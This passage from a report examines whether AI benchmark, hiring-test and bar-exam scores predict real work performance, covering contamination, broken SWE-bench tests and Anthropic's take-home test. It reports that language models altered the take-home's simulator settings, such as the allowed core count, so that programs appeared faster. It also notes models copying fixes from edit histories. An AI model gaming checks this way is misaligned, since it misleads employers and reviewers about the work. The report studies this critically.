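In the last experiment, the models had to supply a hidden wrong option or a missing word from each of the 513 questions. On average, they showed at least one sign of memorization on 72.5% of the questions. Most of these signs are weak, because the researchers accepted a wrong option if half of its words matched, and anyone might guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced a wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence, because even a subject expert has little reason to know the exact wording of a wrong answer.

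DeepSeek-R1's results look faulty. It got 29% of the original questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and it never supplied the exact missing word, while the other five models did at least half the time. An error in collecting or scoring its answers seems more likely than Reddy M and Karmakar's explanation, a special kind of memorization.

### Psychological questionnaires

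Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. When they hid the most informative word of an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time. When they asked for a whole item by its number, the average model's text was no closer to the original (similarity 0.31) than a generic description of the trait was (0.32). Most models had therefore not memorized much of the exact text.

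The models matched questionnaire items to traits almost perfectly, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. When the researchers named a target score for an item, GPT-5's answers missed it by 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. Han and colleagues count these results as contamination, but a psychology student who had never seen the questionnaire could also tell that an item about worrying measures neuroticism. Either way, a model that can identify which answers indicate conscientiousness can give them on request, so its score gives an employer poor evidence of how it will perform on the job.

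### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks resemble work samples, and auditors have found both memorized solutions and faulty scoring in them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that programmers reported in public software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden automated tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers screened the problems for fairness.

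*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explains why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description did not mention that name, so correct fixes that used another name failed.

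OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If all of them were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which means much of the remaining room for improvement may not have been real.

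A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. To look for memorization more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, supplied the original fix with the correct line numbers, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but not the number of problems each model remembered, so the audit proves that the models were exposed to some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

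### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

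Some of these flaws can raise scores. Engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on who judged them, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests may explain many of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorization may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

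The models almost certainly got better at programming in those eight months. But an employer could not tell from the 80.3% how many of its own bugs such a model would fix.

### What memorization can do to a pass mark

Suppose an employer requires 70% on a knowledge test. A model saw 30% of the items in training and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the rest:

score = (0.30 × 95%) + (0.70 × 60%) = 28.5% + 42% = 70.5%

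The model passes, although it would score 60% on a new test of the same difficulty. Its score is inflated by the share of seen items multiplied by the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen items, here 0.30 × 35 = 10.5 points. If the share were 13.8%, as flagged by Reddy M and Karmakar's web search of MMLU, the same gap would add 4.8 points and the model would fail.

| Situation | Score on the test | Score on a sound, new test |
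|---|---|---|
| No seen items, 60% correct | 60% | 60% |
| 30% seen, 60% correct on the rest | 70.5% | 60% |
| 30% seen, 85% correct on the rest | 88% | 85% |
| No seen items, but 10% of items reject every correct answer; 75% correct on the rest | 67.5% | 75% |

Memorization changes the decision only in the second row. The model in the third row would have passed anyway, and the one in the last row fails because of defects in the test. An employer who discounts every high score as memorization will sometimes reject a model that could do the work.

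### Recalling an item and knowing the field

Jobs require some recall. A tax adviser should remember the tax rules, and it is fine to have learned them from the same textbook the examiner used. Applicants who remember what they have read score higher on job knowledge tests, which predict performance fairly well in people. A model that learned the rules from its training data has that knowledge too.

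A model may be able to answer a test question only because it has seen that question before. An employer can check for this by changing the facts so that the correct answer changes. For example, if a contract is void because the signer was 16, the employer can make the signer 40. A model that knows the rule will change its answer, while one that remembers the item may still answer "void". Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing such changes before scoring and reporting the results on both versions with their margins of error. Their changes would alter names and numbers or add irrelevant details while keeping the correct method the same. If the results differ by no more than chance would explain, the comparison provides no evidence of memorized patterns.

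In software tests, it can be hard to separate memorized answers from useful job knowledge. While working on one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes that a later version had added an option called `edit_only`. The hidden tests required that option, although the problem description did not ask for it. An experienced programmer might also know those release notes and find them useful at work, but on the benchmark they gave the model details of the eventual repair. A company's own software has no published future version to recall, so passing in this way does not show that the model can work out a repair itself.

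## Cases in which a model sat the same hiring test or licensing exam as people

Models have also taken the actual tests that employers and licensing bodies give to people. The best-documented case is a hiring test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

Performance engineers make programs run faster on accelerators, the specialized chips that AI companies use to train and run models. In late 2023 Anthropic had more promising applicants for this job than it could interview, so Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test. He describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. More than 1,000 candidates have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at the company.

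Candidates receive a slow but working program for an imaginary chip that Hume simulated in software. The program moves a batch of items down a branching tree, looking up a value and doing some arithmetic at each step. The score is the number of clock cycles the chip needs to finish, so lower is better. The chip can carry out several instructions in one cycle and apply one instruction to eight numbers at once, and candidates rewrite the program to use as much of that capacity as they can. Hume wanted the task to resemble the job without requiring specialist knowledge. Candidates worked in their own editors and could use AI tools, as they would at work.

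*Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, by a programmer who writes as corsix, explains that the main obstacle is fetching values from memory. The obvious approach fetches 4,096 values, and the chip can fetch only two per cycle, so it needs at least 2,048 cycles. But near the top of the tree, there are only a few values an item could need. A program can load them once and choose among them, which removes more than half the fetches. With this and other tricks, the computation fits into fewer than 1,000 cycles.

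### How the models overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a new version of the test there. It put more weight on clever optimization and less on debugging. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours because candidates' trouble finding four free hours was delaying hiring by weeks.

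The second version lasted several months. Hume then watched an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in an ordinary session. The model passed Anthropic's threshold in under an hour and stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that memory speed ruled out anything faster. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and it found the trick. After two hours it had matched the best result any person had achieved in that time.

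Hume's hint matters because engineers seldom have a colleague who already knows how fast the finished program can be. The candidate who set the human record also had help, having relied heavily on Claude 4.

Anthropic also ran the models in what it calls a test-time compute harness, software that lets a model use more computation on a task. The table lists the cycle counts Hume published. Candidates started from a program that took 18,532 cycles.

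| Model and conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about the best human result in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) reported that the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had within the two-hour limit. According to a footnote, the method collects several attempts by the model and selects from among them. If only one attempt in ten reaches a given cycle count, the best of 20 independent attempts will reach it 88% of the time. An employer could also run 20 attempts at a work task, but picking the best one is easy on this test only because the simulator counts the cycles. Much of an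 engineer's work, such as designing a new system, has no comparable measure.

According to the same footnote, Opus 4.5 matched the best-ever human candidate when it had no time limit. Two months later, Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was well ahead of anything Claude had achieved, even after many hours. Both statements can be true if the footnote refers to the best candidate under the two-hour limit.

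Anthropic then released the test to the public and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to apply for a job. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) reported 1,218 cycles in February 2026. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* (lorenzobattistela) reported 1,158, which ranked only 32nd on a public leaderboard. Entrants could use AI, so these scores don't reliably show what people can do unaided. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, matthewtejo describes knowing almost nothing about the subject at first and reaching 1,474 cycles, which met the recruiting threshold, with a chatbot's help.

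Newer models have done much better. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the page for a community leaderboard, lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour run. Outsiders cannot tell whether that beats the best human solution, because Anthropic (2026) withheld the best human cycle count in its notes to the released test. By then, people had also posted solutions and explanations online, and the model may have trained on some of them.

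According to the same notes, every solution below 1,300 cycles on the first day after the release was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In Anthropic's example, a model rewrites the program to use several processor cores, gets no improvement, finds that the simulator allows only one core, and "fixes" that setting. A manager who sees only the cycle count would believe that the program had become faster, though a reviewer can easily catch the change by reading the code.

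### Whether the test predicts performance

Hume writes that the test "proved predictive", and the evidence is a handful of strong hires. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, joined Anthropic, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Anthropic was willing to hire several of the team's best engineers straight out of their undergraduate degrees because they had done well on the test.

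These accounts are encouraging, and work samples predict performance moderately well in people. But Anthropic has not published a validity coefficient, and it presumably turned away most low scorers, so nobody knows how they would have done on the job. Hume also designed the test and knew the scores when judging the hires, the same flaw that led Roth and colleagues to exclude some studies of work samples. With dozens of hires, the company could calculate a coefficient, though fewer of them would have taken the same version because the test changed.

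Opus 4.5's result is a single case, which can show that something is possible. The model wrote a faster program than any applicant had managed in two hours. The result also showed that the test no longer worked for its original purpose, since an applicant could submit the model's program. Finding out whether models that score higher make better performance engineers would require test scores and job performance data for many models.

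Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, told VentureBeat that the result was "a sign, maybe, of what's to come" in how useful models can be at work. But he added that models are further ahead in engineering than in other fields.

Anthropic kept hiring people for the job, which gives some evidence of the gap between the test score and usefulness at work. Hume wrote in January 2026 that the team's engineers still had plenty to do, including difficult debugging, systems design, performance analysis, working out how to verify correctness, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume considers all of this work hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The two-hour version of the test had also put less weight on debugging.

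Anthropic also said in its announcement that the test does not cover collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years. The test also simplifies the technical work. As corsix points out, every instruction takes one cycle, the program has no branches or loops to manage, and the chip has no cache, a small fast memory that complicates real optimization. Corsix still calls the challenge "an OK proxy" for compiler work, but says it would be better without the two-hour limit.

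### Why the replacement gave up realism

Hume first tried to replace the test with another realistic problem, based on one of the trickiest optimizations Hume had done at Anthropic. The task was to rearrange a table of data on a chip without causing memory delays. Opus 4.5 found a solution Hume had not considered, which was to rearrange the whole computation instead of the data. This would not have worked in the real case, so the model had scored well by exploiting a difference between the test and the job. Hume ruled out that solution, but the model still solved the problem when it had more time to think. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip, and Hume suspects that the model had learned from their work.

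Hume next wrote a set of puzzles that use a tiny, heavily restricted set of instructions, inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume gave it, and colleagues confirmed that people could outperform the model on the set. In early results, candidates' scores correlated well with the quality of their past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate had.

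Hume regretted that the new test was less realistic, but called realism a luxury "we no longer have". In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, Anthropic replaced a sample of the job with a sign. It can do this with people because someone who copes well with strange puzzles will probably also cope well with real chips. The puzzles would be a poor test of Opus 4.5, which failed at them but did very well on a task much closer to the job. An employer who trusted the new test would underrate the model for ordinary optimization work.

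### What licensing exams are for

Licensing exams have a narrower purpose than hiring tests. They are meant to keep out people who lack the minimum knowledge a profession requires, not to predict which of those who pass will do the job best. The evidence for them therefore comes mostly from their content, and the result that counts is a pass or a fail. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, notes that US states almost always publish pass rates rather than percentiles for the bar exam, which lawyers must normally pass to practice.

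Such an exam is also only one of several requirements. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, sets an exam for applicants. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), they must already have a law degree, a professional legal qualification, a clean criminal record and at least five years of relevant experience. The process ends with an interview about their personal characteristics and professional skills.

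The exam can leave a lot out because the other requirements cover it. Someone with five years in practice has dealt with missing documents, unclear instructions and deadlines. A model that passes the exam has shown it can answer the questions, so an employer has to check the rest another way.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Many US states use this exam. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and the other half from essays and practical writing tasks.

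The exam's developers do not publish percentiles, so the figure had to come from elsewhere. Martínez traces it to a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and these repeat takers score lower than first-time takers. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. In one year, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

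Martínez used the same GPT-4 bar exam score but compared it with different groups of test takers. The percentiles for first-time test takers and for those who passed are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | not given | not given |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
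| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives about the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the whole exam in the last group. The researchers who ran the original simulation reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the original researchers had graded the essays, so even the 298 is uncertain.

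Which percentile to use depends on the question. Martínez argues in NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that first-time test takers are the fairest comparison group in general, and that people who passed are the fairest for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers. A law firm chooses among people who passed, so it should use the last row. That row puts GPT-4 near the middle overall and close to the bottom in writing, which is much closer to a lawyer's work than multiple choice.

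Martínez also doubts that the exam measures lawyers' competence well, whether people or models take it. It covers general legal principles, not the law of any one state. People also take it closed-book, while a model can in effect draw on much of its training text.

### Multiple choice and written work

More recent studies have found a similar gap between the objective and written parts of legal exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four Indian exams with objective questions, including two that select judges in Delhi. Five graders also marked the model's answers, alongside a human's, to three written papers from the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. All five gave the model a lower total than the human, by 9 to 50 points. On average, the model scored about the same as the human on advocacy and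 ethics but 12 points lower on leading cases.

*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on only the multiple-choice part of the 2024 Japanese bar exam. The model averaged 67 points out of 175, below the pass mark of 93. Shin then trained it on the previous five years' exams in their original format, which raised its score to 92.3. Having the model check its own answers raised the score to 94.7, a narrow pass with just under half of the questions fully correct.

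Training on past questions split into separate true-or-false statements did not help, and the model scored 64. Shin argues that the answers have too many possible combinations for the model to have passed by learning common answer patterns. Even so, much of the gain seems to come from practice with the exam's format, which clients do not use.

Karp and colleagues came closest to real exam conditions. In 2025 they gave three models the Polish appeal chamber's exam just after the human candidates took it. The models had the same time limits and one attempt, and the researchers did not see the questions in advance or correct the answers. Unlike the candidates, the models could search a database of laws and past rulings. The first part was a 50-question knowledge test. In the second part, the models wrote a judgment in an invented case and needed 50 points to pass. The official examining committee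 marked the judgments, and the researchers also had GPT-4o grade them against the same criteria.

| Model | Knowledge test (out of 100) | Judgment, marked by the committee (out of 100) | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 70 | 8 | 85 |

Claude scored 40 partly because limits on how often the researchers could call the model let it answer only 30 questions before time ran out. It got 20 of them right. GPT-4.1 scored 74 with the search system the researchers chose, which had worked best on earlier exam papers, where GPT-4.1 had scored 88%. After the exam, they found that a simpler system would have raised its score to 84.

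The committee had expected anyone who could look up the law to score more than 90 on the knowledge test. The models' judgments were much worse. All three models got zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that did not exist or did not apply, and GPT-4.1 built its reasoning around a problem that was not in the case. The committee would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors, whatever their total scores. Yet in an earlier trial on about 100 cases, GPT-4.1 had extracted facts such as dates and fees almost perfectly, so its success at that step of the job did not show that it could do the next.

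The judgments looked professional, and at first glance even the committee thought they were sound. GPT-4o's grades reflected only that first impression, so an employer who had used it as the examiner would have passed all three models with high marks, including the one the experts gave 8.

A failure like this shows less than a success would. It shows only that these three systems, as the researchers set them up, could not write an acceptable judgment in that case. The models date from 2025, and a newer one with better search tools might well pass. A pass would show the chamber that the model could write one sound judgment from a tidy summary of the facts, but Karp and colleagues point out that in real cases the facts have to come from a collection of legal documents.

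## Studies that correlate test scores with work performance across models

Researchers can calculate a validity coefficient across a group of models, but not for a single model. They give many models the same test, have each do some separate work, and correlate the two sets of scores. This is the closest AI counterpart of a human validation study, with the models as the applicants. It is better in one respect, because researchers can put the lowest-scoring model to work as easily as the highest, whereas employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done the job.

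These studies need enough models that really differ from one another and a criterion that resembles a job. Both are hard to find, and so far researchers have mostly used other test tasks as the criterion.

### Commonsense benchmarks as predictors

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, correlated test scores with task performance across 23 open-weight models from six families. They used four well-known common-sense benchmarks in place of a hiring test. In one, the model predicts how an everyday scene will probably continue, and in another, WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous phrase refers to. The criterion was performance on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge about people and events, such as working out what someone wrongly believes, tracking physical changes as events unfold, and recognizing sarcasm.

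The benchmarks predicted some tasks much better than others. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but on one measure of success several benchmarks correlated negatively with a task about what speakers imply. Each benchmark's average correlation with accuracy across the eight tasks was between 0.28 and 0.38. That is close to the human figure for work samples, but an employer who relied on the average would be badly misled about some of the tasks. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places, compared with an average of 7.7 places if the two rankings of the 23 models were unrelated.

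A benchmark might also predict a task only because bigger and generally better models do well on both. Gevers and Daelemans tested this by adjusting both sets of scores for model size, model family and results on three benchmarks of grammar, science and mathematics. None of the remaining correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

They also fitted a prediction formula to five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. For the false-belief task, size and general capability alone gave an *R*² of −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average for every model. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For the task about physical changes, adding them raised *R*² from 0.04 to 0.45. On four other tasks, the commonsense scores helped less or helped on only one measure. The formula failed on sarcasm and on a task about speakers'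 emotions.

The benchmarks' subject labels were a poor guide to which tasks they would predict, since across all the pairs, benchmarks correlated slightly less with tasks on their own subject than with other tasks. Researchers had already filtered or reworded all four benchmarks to remove faults, but the new versions predicted the tasks no better. A reworded WinoGrande had a correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task.

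Some of the failures may be noise. The emotion task had 31 items, so a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The researchers also scored the probability each model assigned to the listed answers, so the models didn't write anything. The study is good evidence that one short language test can be a poor guide to another, but it did not measure work performance.

### How many models a study needs

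The human figures suggest what size of correlation to look for. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of test takers must be about:

*n* ≈ (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3

The standard transformation artanh makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly the same at every value of *r*. The corrected validity of work samples is *r* = 0.33, which gives an artanh *r* of 0.343 and an *n* of about 70. The figure for cognitive ability tests since 2000 is 0.22, which gives an *n* of about 160.

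| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 160 |
| 0.33 | 70 |
| 0.56 | 23 |
| 0.71 | 13 |

A study of 23 models can therefore reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more, and controls and multiple comparisons raise that minimum. So Gevers and Daelemans's null result after controls is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing. The first two rows also assume that researchers measure work performance without error. With the uncorrected human correlations of 0.16 and 0.26, the number of models needed rises to about 304 and 114, respectively.

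Models from one family are not independent cases. They share training data and methods, and developers often make one from another by shrinking it or training it further. Suppose one developer trains heavily on both programming puzzles and customer emails. All its models will do well at both, and the two sets of scores will correlate across the sample even if skill at puzzles contributes nothing to writing emails. If a study has *n* models in families of equal size *m*, it is worth roughly this many independent ones:

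effective number ≈ *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*<sub>test</sub>*ρ*<sub>work</sub>)

Each *ρ* is the correlation between members of the same model family, one for test scores and the other for work performance. If both are 0.7, a study of 70 models in families of five provides only about as much information as a study of 24 independent models.

Large public collections of models become much smaller once researchers remove near-copies. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and kept 591. Even those may not be independent, because the last screening step compared only the models' names and sizes. There may be fewer than 160 independent models that an employer would seriously consider.

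### Ranking agents by how well their rank holds

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose that leaderboards rank agents by "predictive validity" instead of average score. They define this as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tested tasks and their ranks on unseen ones. This correlation describes a whole ranking, not a single agent, so they also propose a score for each agent. The score is the agent's average result minus penalties for a rank that changes between sets of tasks and for results that vary a lot from task to task. They have not yet set the weights or tested the score.

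They suggest three ways to obtain unseen tasks. The least demanding is to hold back a random part of the benchmark. A harder test is to rank agents on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and see whether the ranking holds for another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest is to reword the requests, rename the machines or add irrelevant details.

Their main evidence is a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for carrying out the work, across 13 teams. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the true validity could be as good as that of most human hiring tests. The planning correlation is quite high and better established, but the hidden tasks belonged to the same family of benchmarks as the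 public ones. The correlation may therefore reflect reliability more than validity, as Robertson and Kandola warned about work samples in 1982.

Patel and colleagues also cite an analysis by Bandel and colleagues in which rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Rankings on one benchmark could therefore predict rankings on another well or poorly, depending on the pair.

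Agents can keep the same ranking even when their success rates change greatly. In another study they describe, agents succeeded on 84.1% of problems with bearings but 42.7% of problems with motors, although the tasks had the same format. When requests were vague, as a machine operator's might be, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. If every agent's success rate dropped by the same amount, the rank correlation would be perfect, but the employer would still get worse performance than the test scores suggested.

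Apart from Bandel and colleagues' analysis, the evidence comes from industrial maintenance, much of it from unpublished project reports. Patel and colleagues acknowledge having no data that link their rankings to results in deployment, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. Their proposal would make leaderboards more informative about unseen test tasks, but someone would still have to show that the rankings hold for jobs.

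### The case for a general factor

Evidence also suggests that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even across categories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

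Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among mental tests given to people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, whereas in people it usually accounts for 40% to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported that a general factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks.

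If performance at work depends on the same factor, almost any sound benchmark will help an employer choose the better of two models, even for tasks nobody tested. A model's score might then be better evidence of its untested abilities, relative to other models, than a person's score is of theirs. The employer still couldn't use it to tell how the model compares with a person.

Researchers disagree about whether one factor is enough to explain the scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors explained the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word of a text. These factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning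 but worse at predicting text, which would be hard to explain if all the scores reflected a single ability. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second method that handles small samples better gave similar results.

### Weak and strong models in one sample

Many of the high correlations come from samples that mix very weak models with very strong ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. One of the benchmarks it analyzed covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a much wider range than employers usually choose from.

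Range restriction, which lowers correlations in human studies, has the same effect here. If a narrower group has *u* times the spread of test scores, and the relationship between test and work is otherwise the same, the correlation in that group is:

*r*<sub>narrow</sub> = *u* *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Suppose test scores correlate 0.80 with work performance across weak and strong models. If the test scores of the models on an employer's shortlist have half the spread, the correlation among those models is 0.40 / √0.52, or about 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it is about 0.32.

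| Models compared | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better at the work |
|---|---|---|
| All, weak and strong | 0.80 | 80% |
| Half the spread of scores | 0.55 | 69% |
| A quarter of the spread | 0.32 | 60% |

All three correlations can be correct, but which one is relevant depends on the models a company is choosing between. The correlation across the wide range of models is relevant to a company deciding whether a small, cheap model can replace a large one. For a company choosing among the best models from three developers, that correlation far overstates how well test scores predict work performance.

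Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shows how much release dates can matter. Among 19 models, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. After he removed the general rise in scores over time, the share fell to 77%. The common dimension was still strong, so progress over time cannot explain all of it. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% among models released in the year to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. This drop is consistent with developers beginning to specialize, but the later group contains only four models.

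### Why the factor need not be the human one

Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the test takers differ. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative method, notes that it therefore misses any ability that all the models of a generation have or all lack. If every current model lost track of a project after a week, correlations between their scores would not reveal it. The factors can also change as developers replace the models every few months, whereas the structure of human abilities is fairly stable. The available benchmarks are narrower than the test batteries psychologists use. Ilić and Gignac's tests, for instance, did not measure spatial ability or short-term memory.

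The general factor may also have a different cause in models than in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard scores is largely a proxy for model size, a design setting with no counterpart in people. That factor disappeared when the analysis accounted for size separately. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated 0.54 with the general factor, so it explains a good part of the differences but not all. They leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned from training on similar material.

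Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in all of them. Benchmark correlations would look much the same in both.

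An employer's job might differ from the work developers have trained models to do. If the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability, a high score suggests that a model will also do well at unusual work that no developer has trained for. On the contingent view, the factor reflects developers' training choices, and a high score mainly predicts performance on the kinds of work they chose. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent view in a second, weaker dimension of the scores. Models at one end of it, mostly versions of Claude, do relatively well as agents and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. A better check would be whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also correlates with the general factor. Outsiders would struggle to run this check because they don't know what the models saw in training and so can't tell what is unusual.

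### Predicting success from the demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks by what they require, an approach that doesn't need a large group of models. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and volume of work. Each rubric rates a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers then gave the questions to 15 models.

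A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't compensate. An employer would need a stricter standard, since failing half the time is unacceptable in most jobs.

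The researchers trained a separate statistical program for each model to predict, from the demand ratings, which questions the model would get right. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50.

| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
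| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

A fine-tuned language model given the questions themselves did as well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which announced the paper's publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. For tasks left out of training, the ADeLe Team reports 0.85.

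The method avoids two problems of correlating scores across models. It uses thousands of questions as cases instead of a few dozen models, and it predicts whether a given model will succeed, not whether it will beat another. It can also show which abilities a test requires. Zhou and colleagues rated civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning and found that the questions also require considerable knowledge and other abilities, so a model could fail such a test without being bad at logic.

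An employer could in principle rate a job's tasks on the same scales, but the ratings and forecasts come from benchmark questions that rarely cover social situations or work in which an agent has to act and adapt. Few of the questions were very hard, and forecasts for the reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. A job probably differs from these benchmarks at least as much as they differ from one another, so 0.75 is a better guide than 0.84 to what an employer could expect, and even 0.75 may be too high.

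## Comparisons of model output with professional work

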